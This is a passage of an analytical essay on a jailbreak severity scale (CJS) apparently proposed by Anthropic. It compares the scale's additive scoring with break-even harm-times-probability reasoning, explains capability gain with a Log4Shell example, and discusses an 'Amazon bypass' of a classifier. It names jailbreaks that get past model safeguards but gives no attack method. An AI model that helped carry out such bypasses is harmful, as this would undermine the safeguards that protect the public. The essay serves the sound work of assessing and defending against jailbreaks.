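The first two axes are mainly about the harm one attacker can do, and the last two about how many attackers can do it and how soon. The break-even calculation multiplies harm by probability, while the scale adds its scores. The two approaches agree if each extra point multiplies the underlying quantity by a constant factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities themselves. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit", so it seems to intend roughly this, but it hasn't shown that a point on one axis is worth as much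 as a point on another.

Measuring capability gain against existing tools also accounts for attackers who can switch models. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. No other tool could find the flaw then, so the jailbreak would have been severe. Every scanner detects it today, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and automatically rate CJS-0.

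Evaluators can raise the final rating above the total, for example if a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes worse in combination with another, but they can't lower it below the total. This builds in some of the caution of a robust game. It could also make ratings drift upwards, since evaluators can only correct scores that seem too low.

A developer can't yet put a CJS level into the break-even formula, because CJS levels and lost helpfulness aren't measured in the same unit. The levels could still help developers set priorities. If Anthropic was right that the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing new, the capability gain from the bypass was close to zero, and the scale would have given little reason to add the classifier that followed.
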